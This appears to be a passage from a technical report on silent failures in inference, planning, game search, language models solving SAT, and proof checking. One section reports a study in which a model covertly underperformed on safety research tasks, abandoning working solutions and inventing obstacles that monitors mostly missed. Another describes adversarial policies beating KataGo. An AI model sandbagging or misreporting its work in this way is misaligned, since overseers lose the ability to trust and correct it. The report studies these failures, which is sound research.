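A sampler can need a very long run to give the right probabilities. Suppose the plausible rewards form two groups with probabilities of 90% and 10%, separated by candidates a million times less probable than those in either group. A sampler that starts in the smaller group accepts a step into the gap about once in a million attempts, so in a run of 10,000 steps it has at most a 1% chance of entering the gap. Nearly every run that starts there therefore gives 100% probability to a group that should have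 10%.

### When goal inference is hard

The technician had only two possible goals. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) studies people who pursue several goals at once. In one example, a mother sees her son reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar, and infers both how hungry he is and whether he wants something sweet. Three levels of hunger and a yes or no for sweetness give six combinations to compare, but 20 yes/no goals would give about a million.

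Blokpoel proved that finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard by translating SAT formulas into goal inference. Each variable becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks. Each clause becomes an observed action that is certain if the clause is true and impossible if it is false. A combination of goals explains all the actions only if it satisfies the formula. In the rota formula, the three clauses would become three actions, and having goals a and c would explain them all.

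Some restrictions make the problem tractable, but others that sound just as helpful don't. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, list results that Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues published in 2013:

| What has to be small | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of goals, and possible values of each goal | Yes |
| Uncertainty about the best answer, and possible values of each goal | Yes |
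| Number of goals, observed actions, and options for each action | No |
| Possible values of each goal, observed actions, and options for each action | No |

A user can count the goals and their values before running the program, but usually learns the uncertainty about the best answer only after the program has found that answer. This makes the uncertainty condition much less useful for prediction. The research aimed to explain how people infer each other's goals so quickly, but the results apply equally to a program that solves the same problem.

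Approximating the answer doesn't generally remove the difficulty. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, explain that most forms of approximation are also intractable unless the inputs are restricted. They also point out that "approximate" can mean almost as probable as the best answer, similar to it, or likely to be it. An answer can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. If the best combination of goals has a probability of 31% and another has 30%, the second is an excellent approximation by probability, yet the two may have no goals in common.

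Sampling can work well when unobserved details rarely change which explanation is better. Suppose a program guesses those details at random, finds the better of two explanations for each guess, and takes a majority vote. If one explanation is better for 90% of the possible guesses, a vote among 11 samples picks the other about 0.03% of the time. If it is better for 51%, the vote picks the other about 47% of the time. The answer has the same form in both cases, so the program should also report how close the vote was.

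### What the usual checks can miss

Statisticians have several ways of checking Bayesian computations, and each is aimed at a particular kind of error.

One check is to run several samplers, called chains, from different starting points and compare their results. If the differences between chains are large relative to the variation within each, at least one hasn't explored enough. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the chains can all miss the same rewards. Suppose only 5% of starting points lead to the group of rewards with 90% of the probability. Four chains will then all miss that group 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and they will agree with one another.

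Simulation-based calibration tests the program on artificial people whose rewards are known. It draws a reward from the prior, simulates someone acting on it, runs the inference and records where the true reward ranks among the sampled ones. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. This can expose bugs and stuck samplers, but it only checks the inference against the model that generated the behaviour. If the simulated technicians choose their steps with the same three-move planner that the inference uses, the program passes. Exposing the shallow planner requires a simulation with a deeper one. Similarly, the program that misjudged the person with a sweets habit would pass if the simulation assumed that people usually pick what they prefer.

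A predictive check tests whether the inferred reward predicts behaviour well, preferably behaviour the program hasn't seen. The goal "going to the storeroom" correctly predicts the technician's first six steps. The prediction fails only when the technician walks past the storeroom, and by then the assistant may already have acted on that goal.

All three checks can miss a wrong answer about the engineer who always tests code. Suppose the program's designer assumed a 95% prior probability that the engineer cares about testing. The observations fit both rewards equally well, so the correct result is still 95%. The chains agree on it, and calibration shows no error in the computation. Both rewards correctly predict that the engineer will keep testing. The program can still be wrong about this engineer, because its answer comes entirely from the designer's assumption. Comparing the final probability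 with the prior would reveal this, since the two are the same.

### Small errors in the reward, large losses in use

A learned reward can be accurate on average and still lead to very bad decisions. Suppose a learned reward function is exactly right for every action except one, whose true reward is −10 but whose learned reward is +10. If that action makes up one in 10,000 of the actions in the test data, the average error is only 0.002. But an agent that maximises the learned reward will choose it every time. If the best alternative is worth 1, the agent loses 11 on each decision compared with the best available policy, a loss called regret.

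Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that the problem is general. A sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. This is because the error on one action can be as large as the average error divided by that action's share of the data. In the example, guaranteeing an error below 1 on the rare action would require an average error below 0.0001. If the action never appeared in the data, no average error would be low enough. Leike and colleagues' proposal assumes that we can learn people's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy", but the accuracy needed depends on how rarely the data includes the actions that an optimiser might choose.

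Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give conditions that rule out this gap. Some near-optimal policy must be worth almost the same under the learned reward as under the true reward, and the learned reward must never exceed the true reward. Suppose a good policy is worth 9 under the true reward and 8.9 under the learned reward. The best policy under the learned reward is then worth at least 8.9 under that reward, and at least as much under the true reward, because the learned reward is never higher than the true one. The rare action above violates the second condition, because its learned reward is 20 too high.

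Zhao and colleagues meet both conditions, with high probability, by lowering the estimated reward wherever data is scarce. Their algorithms run in polynomial time when the environment is small enough that every state can be listed, and they need a polynomial amount of data if that data covers the relevant states well enough. The method protects against estimation error but not ambiguity, because it cautiously estimates each reward that would explain the expert's behaviour without determining which one the expert has.

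An inferred reward can have the right optimal policy and still fail if the agent's learning algorithm can't find that policy. In a 5 × 5 grid world, Cooke and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to infer a reward whose optimal policy was correct. They then trained agents on it with DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, using 500 random seeds. The agents got stuck in one place instead of reaching the goal. The researchers could detect this because they had the original reward to score the agents with. Someone who uses IRL because they have no such reward could score the agents only with the inferred one.

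### Can these failures be predicted?

Empirical hardness models predict the running time of SAT solvers from features of the instance. None of these studies fits a similar statistical model to predict wrong rewards, but they do suggest features it could use. The number of goals and their possible values indicate whether exact inference is feasible. The share of plans that stop before reaching a goal indicates how much the answer depends on the planner's cut-off. Events that can't happen in the observed environment but could happen where the system will be used indicate where the reward is unconstrained.

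Simulated people, whose true rewards are known, could easily supply the training data. This would work well for predicting errors from shallow planning or stuck samplers, since a slower, more thorough computation can provide the right answer. It would work much less well for errors caused by a wrong model of the person, because a simulator can include only the habits and short-sightedness its designers know about, and so can't supply examples of what the designers misunderstand about people.

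## When do planners and language models fail without saying so?

Reward inference requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward, so a planner's mistakes can become mistakes about what people want. AI agents also depend on planners or similar search methods to decide what to do next.

### Classical planning

A classical planning problem has a list of conditions that are each true or false, a starting state, some goals and a set of operators. An operator is an action with preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. Suppose an agent has to update the software on a running server, and the server must be running again afterwards. It has four operators:

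- back up: requires a running server and creates a backup;
- stop: requires a running server and stops it;
- update: requires a backup and a stopped server, and installs the new software;
- start: requires a stopped server and starts it.

The shortest plan uses the operators in this order. With three conditions (running, backed up, updated) there are only eight states to search, but with 40 there are about a trillion.

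*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. To show that the problem is hard, Bylander takes any computation that uses polynomial memory and turns each step it could make at each memory cell into an operator. Deciding whether a plan exists then also determines how the computation ends.

The other half of the proof has to cover extremely long plans. If 40 conditions act as the digits of a binary counter and the operators add one, counting from all zeros to all ones takes 2⁴⁰ − 1 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. A planner can't store that plan in polynomial memory, but it can determine that the plan exists. It picks a possible halfway state, checks whether the first half of the steps can reach that state and the second half can get from there to the goal, and splits each half in the same way. After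 40 splits each piece is a single step, and the planner has needed to remember only about 40 states at a time. This saves memory but not time, because the planner may have to try every state as the halfway point.

Bylander also worked out which restrictions on the operators make planning easier. A positive precondition requires something to be true, and a positive postcondition makes something true.

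| Restriction on the operators | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| At most two preconditions, both positive, and two postconditions | PSPACE-complete |
| One postcondition | PSPACE-complete |
| Only positive postconditions | NP-complete |
| Only positive preconditions, and one postcondition | Polynomial |
| One precondition, and a fixed number of goals | Polynomial |
| No preconditions | Polynomial |

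Positive postconditions help because no action makes a condition false, so a plan never needs more steps than there are conditions. A user can check all these restrictions by reading the operators before running a planner. The server problem meets none of the last four, since stopping the server makes a condition false and updating it has two preconditions.

Finding the shortest plan is harder still. It is NP-hard even when operators have no preconditions and at most two postconditions. A planner may therefore find a plan quickly without determining how much longer it is than the shortest one.

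A simple program can confirm that a plan works in the planner's model, but not that it is as short as possible, so a planner can also fail silently by returning a needlessly long plan.

### Where random planning problems are hard

In 1996 Bylander generated random planning problems and found a transition like the one in random SAT. As the number of operators grew, the share of problems that had a plan went from almost none to almost all. Away from the transition, very simple methods worked. Bylander's program recognised unsolvable problems just by looking for a goal that no operator could achieve, and when there were many operators, a hill-climbing program found plans without any search.

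Rintanen (2004), in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, found a flaw in this way of generating problems. If there are three operators per condition, each with two postconditions, then an average of three operators achieve any given goal, but by chance about 5% of goals have none. The probability that every goal has at least one operator is about 36% with 20 goals and about 0.6% with 100. As problems grow, nearly all of them become unsolvable simply because some goal has no operator that achieves it.

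Rintanen fixed this with two generators. The first guarantees at least one operator for every goal, and the second, which is stricter, spreads the postconditions evenly. Rintanen then ran three planners, SP, FF and LPG, on solvable problems with 20 conditions and a limit of ten minutes each. SP translates the problem into SAT formulas and runs a clause-learning solver on them. FF follows an estimate of the distance to the goal, and LPG uses local search.

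The hardest solvable problems had about 2 operators per condition with the stricter generator and 2.5 with the looser one. In random SAT, difficulty peaks near the point where half of the problems are solvable, but here it did not. With the looser generator, solvable problems only start to appear in significant numbers at 2 operators per condition, so the hardest ones occur where plans are still uncommon. At the lowest ratios of operators to conditions, Rintanen had to test up to 50,000 problems to find a few hundred with a plan.

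In that range, a user who took every unsuccessful search as proof that no plan exists would nearly always be right. This shortcut would look reliable in testing but fail on the solvable problems that are hardest for planners.

On problems from the stricter generator, SP exceeded the time limit only twice. LPG failed on about 10% of the solvable problems near the peak. FF solved almost all problems with 20 conditions, but with 40 it solved only 4.3% of the hardest ones. Even at six operators per condition, where nearly every problem has a plan, it solved only about 90%. These percentages include only problems that SP could solve, so FF's true success rates may be lower.

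A user also could not tell from a plan how much longer it was than the shortest possible one. On the hardest problems with 20 conditions, FF's plans were often twice as long as the shortest possible plan and LPG's were often three times as long, while SP's were about 1.3 times as long.

Rintanen had no practical way to prove that problems with 40 or 60 conditions were unsolvable, so the study counted a problem as unsolvable if SP found no plan within ten minutes or within a maximum length. Rintanen warns that the true share of solvable problems may be higher.

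FF and LPG were among the best planners on the standard benchmarks of the time, but Rintanen points out that simple problem-specific methods could solve many of those benchmarks in low polynomial time. FF's distance estimates worked well there, but when those estimates are misleading, FF has to search a huge number of states one by one, whereas a SAT solver can rule out whole classes of plans at once. *Parametrized Families of Hard Planning Problems from Phase Transitions* later took hard problems from the phase transitions of NP-complete problems that resemble navigation and scheduling, and again found significant differences between leading planners.

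### Predicting how long a planner will take

Empirical hardness models also work for planners. In 2014, Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues trained random forests to predict the running times of ten versions of seven planners (*Improved Features for Runtime Prediction of Domain-Independent Planners*). They collected 7,571 problems from 180 domains, such as different kinds of delivery or scheduling, and computed up to 311 features of each problem. Some features describe the problem's text, some come from running a planner for one second, and 115 come from translating the problem into SAT and using SATzilla's features.

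For LAMA, a planner that had done well in competitions, 90.5% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the measured time. The test problems were picked at random, so the training data included others from the same domains. When Fawcett and colleagues left a whole domain out of the training data and tested on it, the share fell to 69.8%. The second figure is the better guide for a user with a new kind of problem. In the same comparison, Arvand's typical error rose from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 4.1, but Fast Downward's hardly changed.

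Predictions were also worse on harder problems, where they matter most. The typical error was a factor of 1.6 on the half of the problems that LAMA found easier and 2.6 on the harder half. The real errors on the hardest problems may be larger, because the study recorded every failed run as taking exactly 1,800 seconds, the time limit. Computing the SAT features alone hit this limit on at least a tenth of the problems.

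### Search that misses a short forced loss

Planning is harder against an opponent. Search programs for games often estimate the value of a move by sampling many continuations and recording how often each side wins.

Suppose each player always has 30 possible moves, and a program is considering move A. The opponent has one reply to A that forces a win, because whatever the program does next, one of the opponent's 30 moves ends the game. In every other line, random play gives the program a 70% chance of winning. If the program samples moves at random, the opponent plays both winning moves in only one game out of 900. The program therefore estimates its chance of winning after A at 69.9%, although against a good opponent it is zero.

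Practical programs don't sample purely at random. A common method called UCT samples a reply more often if it has worked well for the opponent, so with enough samples it will find the fatal one. But this takes many samples, because the program still wins 67.7% of random games after the fatal reply, compared with 70% after the others. That gap only becomes as large as the typical random variation after about 800 games per reply, or 24,000 in total. An exhaustive search three moves deep would examine 27,000 sequences and be certain to find the loss.

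In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman called positions like this shallow traps. They found these traps unlikely in Go but surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games. In chess, UCT missed traps that exhaustive search finds, and it spent much of its time exploring lines far deeper than necessary. The output doesn't show that a trap was missed, because the program still returns a move and an estimate in the usual form. Running a short exhaustive search alongside the sampling would catch the shallowest traps.

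### Go programs that lose while expecting to win

Sampling worked well in Go, and the best programs now combine it with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. They play far better than any human, but they have a weakness that almost never matters in ordinary games.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human. It doesn't play Go well in general. It wins by reaching a rare type of position in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a loop and KataGo doesn't detect that the group is in danger. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays close to 100% until shortly before it loses the group.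 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 out of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

Giving KataGo more time to search made the attack less successful but didn't eliminate the weakness. The search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it repeats the network's mistake unless it goes deep enough to reach the capture. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances also depends on that network, so it fails as a warning.

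Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined a version of KataGo that had been trained on hand-made examples of these positions, trained another in repeated rounds against new attackers, and built a third program with a different network architecture. Some of the repairs stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three programs in most games, winning 91% against the version trained on hand-made examples. Most of the reliable new attacks were again based on loops.

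Knowing what type of position a program fails in was therefore not enough to remove the failures. Records of ordinary games could not have revealed them either, because such positions rarely occur unless an opponent aims for them.

### Language models on random 3-SAT

People also give planning, scheduling and verification problems directly to language models in ordinary language. A model's answer looks the same whether the model worked through the problem or guessed, so researchers use random 3-SAT to tell the two apart.

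Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested five main models on formulas with up to 10 variables. They presented some formulas as lists of numbers and others as a menu puzzle, in which each person likes or dislikes certain dishes and everyone must be satisfied. The models had to return a solution or report that none existed. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on 75-variable formulas, 320 at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5.

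| Models | Variables | Low density | Near the threshold | High density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 (Hazra and colleagues) | Up to 10 | High accuracy | About 10% | High accuracy |
| DeepSeek R1 (Hazra and colleagues) | Up to 10 | High accuracy | Higher than the models above reached at any density | High accuracy |
| Most of the 12 models (Zhang and colleagues) | 75 | Close to 100% at 3.5 | Falling | Close to 0% from 5.0 |
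| GPT-5 and o1 (Zhang and colleagues) | 75 | o1 below most others | Mixed | Well above the others |

The two studies seem to disagree about high densities, where the smaller formulas were easy for the models and the larger ones almost impossible. The models did badly on the larger ones because most of them labeled nearly every formula satisfiable, which is correct for almost all formulas at a density of 3.5 and wrong for almost all at 5.5. Near-perfect accuracy at low density was therefore not evidence that a model had solved the formulas.

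To remove this advantage, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of almost identical formulas. They started with unsatisfiable formulas at densities between 3.5 and 4.0 and changed one entry, or deleted one clause, to produce a satisfiable partner. A model scored only if it classified both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gets half of the formulas right but none of the pairs, and guessing at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. With 25 variables, models not designed for extended reasoning typically did worse than random guessing, getting fewer than 20% of the pairs right.

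GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50. Only about 20% of its runs finished with 50 variables, so the 35% must exclude unfinished runs, since the score could not exceed 20% if they were counted. It is therefore based on few pairs. The timeouts were visible failures, but GPT-5 also gave at least one wrong verdict on about two thirds of the pairs it finished, in the same form as its correct verdicts.

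Worst-case complexity doesn't explain all of these errors. SAT is solvable in polynomial time when clauses have only two entries, and GPT-5 remained accurate on such formulas with up to 50 variables, but Claude Opus 4 got almost no pairs right beyond 10. The form of the problem also mattered. Zhang and colleagues translated their 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover, where the task is to choose a limited number of nodes in a graph so that every edge touches at least one of them. The translation preserves the answer, but GPT-5's score with 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. The translated problems are larger, which may explain part of the drop.

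### What the models' reasoning showed

Hazra and colleagues read the reasoning that some models wrote out. GPT-4o set variables one after another and never revised an earlier choice. DeepSeek R1 did backtrack, and it used several rules that real solvers use, such as setting a variable when only one value is possible. But it sometimes stopped with whole branches unexplored and reported that there was no solution. In other cases it overlooked a clause or treated a variable as set after undoing that choice. On one unsatisfiable menu puzzle, it returned an assignment as if it were a solution.

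A formula with 10 variables has only 1,024 assignments, so a short program could have tried them all. When R1 prematurely answered "no solution", it made the same error as the altered rota solver, which prints "unsatisfiable" when it runs out of attempts. The instructions in both studies encouraged this error. Hazra and colleagues told the models to return empty lists if no solution existed, and Zhang and colleagues asked for "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", but neither offered "unknown" as an answer. So the studies don't establish how often the models would have admitted uncertainty if given that option.

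A model's own report of its effort was not a useful check either. Zhang and colleagues asked each model how many choices it had made and how often it had backtracked. A real solver makes the most choices near the threshold, but the models' reported numbers showed no such pattern.

Letting a solver do the search works much better. When Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate the menu puzzles into formulas for a SAT solver, accuracy reached almost 100% at every density. But these puzzles followed a fixed template. With ordinary, ambiguous language, the model might mistranslate a condition, and the solver would then correctly solve the wrong formula.

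The newest model in either study is GPT-5, from August 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these results don't show how large a formula a model from late 2026 can handle. The tests remain useful because anyone can repeat them with new pairs of larger formulas.

### Sizes beyond the training data

Developers have also trained graph networks specifically to solve SAT. These networks repeatedly pass information between a formula's variables and clauses. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) trained two of them, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, on formulas with 16 to 256 variables. The researchers compared both networks with classical search methods, including simulated annealing and Focused Metropolis Search, which repeatedly changes a variable in a violated clause.

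The first two columns of results give the share of solvable formulas with up to 256 variables that each method solved. The last two estimate the highest density at which each method would still work on very large formulas. Solutions disappear at a density of about 4.27 for 3-SAT and 9.93 for 4-SAT.

| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | Density limit, 3-SAT | Density limit, 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
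| NeuroSAT | 84% | 48% | 3.8 | 8.1 or less |
| QuerySAT | 92% | 67% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 99% | 83% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 95% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

QuerySAT comes close to the classical methods on 3-SAT but is clearly worse on 4-SAT, so a test on 3-SAT alone would have been misleading. Both networks also did worse on formulas with 1,024 variables than on those with 256, even though Skenderi and colleagues let them run for longer on larger formulas. The classical methods' performance remained stable as the formulas grew.

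Neural SAT solvers such as QuerySAT return an assignment even when they fail, and it can be nearly correct. On formulas that QuerySAT failed to solve, its assignments violated an average of 0.68% of the clauses, which is about seven out of 1,075 for a formula with 256 variables and 4.2 clauses per variable. Skenderi and colleagues scored only complete assignments, because some earlier networks that gave just a verdict had declared graphs colourable with fewer colours than they needed.

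Language models use a different type of network, the transformer, which can have the same problem with size. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2025) describes a transformer with weights constructed by hand to carry out a backtracking search. It solved every test formula up to the size it was built for. The researchers also trained ordinary transformers on step-by-step records of the same search. These did well on new formulas of the sizes used in training, even from other distributions, but were unreliable on larger ones. So a transformer can represent the right procedure, but training on examples doesn't guarantee that it learns one that works at every size.

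Accuracy may decline gradually or suddenly as problems get harder. On Zhang, Chen and Chen's pairs, scores fell smoothly as formulas grew. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured difficulty by the depth of logical reasoning required, and found that performance stayed stable up to a critical depth and then collapsed. If accuracy can collapse like this, good results at the sizes tested are weak evidence about even slightly harder problems.

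### Guessing instead of abstaining

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has directly measured how often recent models guess, although on factual questions and not SAT. Its AA-Omniscience test lets a model decline to answer. The firm measures what share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly are ones it answers wrongly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the firm's October report, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

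These rates leave out correct answers, so they are not the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, so a test that reports only correct answers gives them the same score. If the first model has a guessing rate of 59%, it gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40 questions, and about 28% of its answers are wrong. If the second has a rate of 4%, it gives one or two wrong answers, and about 3% of its answers are wrong.

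Leading models released within months of each other thus differ by more than a factor of ten in how often they fail silently on this test. A model with a low rate may still not return "unknown" for a formula it could not solve, because recognising that one doesn't know a fact may be quite different from recognising that a search was incomplete. Only a test on hard problems with "unknown" as an option would show whether models that do one also do the other.

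### Failures that follow the framing of a task

All the failures so far depend on the problem or on the solver's ability. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes one that depended on the stated purpose of the work. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when it worked on safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

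The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. A refusal would have been a visible failure, but the model instead did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

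The matched tasks were meant to be equally hard, so no measure of their difficulty could have predicted this gap. But the difficulty helped hide it, because the model left about 84% of the graded items incomplete even under the capabilities framing. Someone who saw only the safety version could have blamed the poor result on how hard the tasks were. The comparison revealed the problem because it changed the framing and kept the work the same.

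## Which answers can be checked, so that failure becomes visible?

Checking a solver's answer can expose a failure that would otherwise be silent. A program can directly test a satisfying assignment, a counterexample (by running the network on it) or a plan (by carrying out its steps). The answers "unsatisfiable", "the property holds" and "no shorter plan exists" rule out every possible example, so the solver has to supply a proof for anyone to check them.

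Such proofs can be very long. Unless NP equals coNP, no proof format has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. Even a plan is easy to check only if it is short, and the plan for the 40-digit counter is long.

### How a solver logs a proof

A clause-learning solver produces most of a proof during its search, because each clause it learns follows from earlier ones. To log the proof, it writes these clauses to a file, ending with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The small formula used earlier to illustrate clause learning shows how a checker replays the file:

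1. x or y
2. x or not y or z
3. not x or z
4. not y or not z
5. y or not z

The solver learned "not z" and then reached a contradiction without guessing again. In DRAT, the standard proof format, its proof has two lines, "not z" and the empty clause.

The checker tests a line by assuming its opposite and filling in forced values. For the first line, it assumes that z is true. Clause 4 then forces y to be false, which leaves clause 5 with no true entry. "Not z" therefore follows from the formula, and the checker adds it as clause 6. The empty clause has no opposite to assume, so the checker starts from the forced values. Clause 6 makes z false, clause 3 makes x false, clause 1 makes y true, and clause 2 fails. This completes the proof without any guessing by the checker.

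Now suppose clause 2 is missing. The formula then has a solution (only y is true), but a buggy solver might still report "unsatisfiable" and write the same two lines. The checker accepts the first line. On the second, it arrives at the same three values but finds no clause that fails, so it rejects the proof.

Finding the next clause that forces a value takes a long time in a large formula, so the LRAT format adds hints that list these clauses in order. Here the hints are 4 and 5 for the first line, and 6, 3, 1 and 2 for the second. Both formats also let a solver add certain clauses that don't follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers need such clauses to log arguments from symmetry, for example.

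### What proofs cost

The annual SAT Competition has required proofs in its main track for about a decade (*The Refutation Gap*, 2026). Its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualify any solver that returns a wrong answer or a wrong proof, and its *Output Format* requires a solver that can't decide a formula to print "UNKNOWN". VNN-COMP does not require a proof that a property holds.

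Proofs can take up a lot of space. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* reports that a few runs in 2014 produced proofs larger than the 100-gigabyte storage limit. The most famous example concerns whether the numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². This is possible for n up to 7,824 but not for 7,825. A solution for 7,824 needs one bit per number, which is less than a kilobyte in total. The proof that no solution exists for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much.

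*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) describes how researchers produced this proof. They split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about 35,000 processor hours, which took two days on a supercomputer. Checking the proofs took another 16,000 processor hours. The proofs were too large to share, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file listing the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 processor hours and then check them.

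*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the check with a program that had itself been proved correct. Solving the cases again took 508 processor days, adding hints took 871, and checking took 2,608, about five times as long as solving. The hints increased the size of the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes. LRAT developed from this approach, and *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking LRAT proofs from CaDiCaL, a leading solver, is now faster than solving. Some researchers also check proofs while the search is still running. *TACAS'26* (2026), an announcement from the SAtRes research group, describes doing this for many solvers that work on a problem together.

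### Counting arguments and optimal solutions

Some solvers use arguments that are awkward to express in clauses, such as counting or adding up inequalities. *PBLean* (2026) explains that formats based on resolution can't record such steps efficiently, which led researchers to develop the VeriPB format. VeriPB treats true as 1 and false as 0, so "x or not y or z" becomes x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1, and each step of a proof can combine inequalities.

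The pigeonhole formula with 21 pigeons and 20 holes, which has no short resolution proof, is easy to refute in this format. Each pigeon is in at least one hole, so its variables add up to at least 1, and the total over all pigeons is at least 21. Each hole has room for one pigeon, so its variables add up to at most 1, though deriving this bound from the clauses takes a few extra steps. The total over all holes is therefore at most 20, which is a contradiction because both totals count the same variables.

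VeriPB can also certify that a solution is the best possible. Suppose a solver looking for the cheapest rota finds one that costs 7. It adds the inequality "cost ≤ 6" and keeps searching. If it derives a contradiction, the rota and the logged steps together prove that 7 is the minimum.

*Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) lists many kinds of solver that can log such proofs, including those for constraint programming and for MaxSAT, where the task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. In *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025) extended proof logging to problems with several competing objectives, with overhead they describe as reasonable. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) covers another family of MaxSAT solvers. For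 these problems, a user can often demand proof that an answer is optimal. However, VeriPB handles only variables that are 0 or 1, so it doesn't directly cover a neural network with real-valued inputs.

### Proofs from neural network verifiers

A verifier can prove that a property holds by recording how it split the problem into cases and why each case contains no counterexample. Once every ReLU unit in a case is fixed as on or off, only linear equations and inequalities remain. If these have no solution, then by Farkas's lemma some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction.

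The two-unit network from earlier had h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and a margin of h₁ − h₂ + 0.2. When both units are on, a counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

- h₁ − h₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0
- h₁ − x = 0
- h₂ − x + 0.5 = 0

Subtracting the second from the first and adding the third gives 0.7 ≤ 0, which is false. The certificate for this case is the list of weights 1, −1 and 1. The verifier may have had to solve a linear program to find these weights, but for each case the checker only has to compute the sum. It also confirms that the cases together cover the whole input range.

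Researchers have tested three main combinations of verifier and checker:

| Verifier and checker | Units in the networks tested | How far to trust the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, with a checker written in Imandra | 32 and 137 | Exact arithmetic, and the checker itself is proved correct |
| PICID, with the checker Carcara | 64 to 1,024 | Exact arithmetic, but nobody has proved the checker correct |
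| NeuralSAT, with APTPchecker | 64 to 3,920 | Relies on Gurobi, a commercial solver that rounds numbers |

The most trustworthy checker has handled only the smallest networks. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues tested it on 456 proofs, and it confirmed them all. Checking took 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification. Marabou's built-in checker took a small fraction of a second, but it uses rounded arithmetic (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025).

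Memory is another obstacle, since the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 180 problems from aircraft collision avoidance, with networks of 300 units. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of them while logging proofs. Having it discard intermediate results that the proof did not use made the proofs 80% smaller and verification 13% slower. With this change, Marabou never ran out of memory, and it solved 151 problems instead of 123.

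PICID combines Marabou with CaDiCaL and writes its proofs in a standard format. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report that writing these detailed proofs made Marabou 18% to 60% slower on properties that hold, but that PICID's better search saved more time than the proofs added. When PICID ran without parallel search, checking the proofs took less time on average than verification on all four benchmarks.

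Carcara fully confirmed 500 of the 504 proofs from these runs. Two had gaps, which PICID had marked where its rounded arithmetic could not support a step, and Carcara rejected the other two. A rejected proof shows only that the verdict lacks support, not that the property is false. In one case, however, PICID wrongly reported that a property held, and Marabou found a counterexample. PICID's proof had gaps in the parts of the search where the error could have occurred, and without the proof this verdict would have looked like any other.

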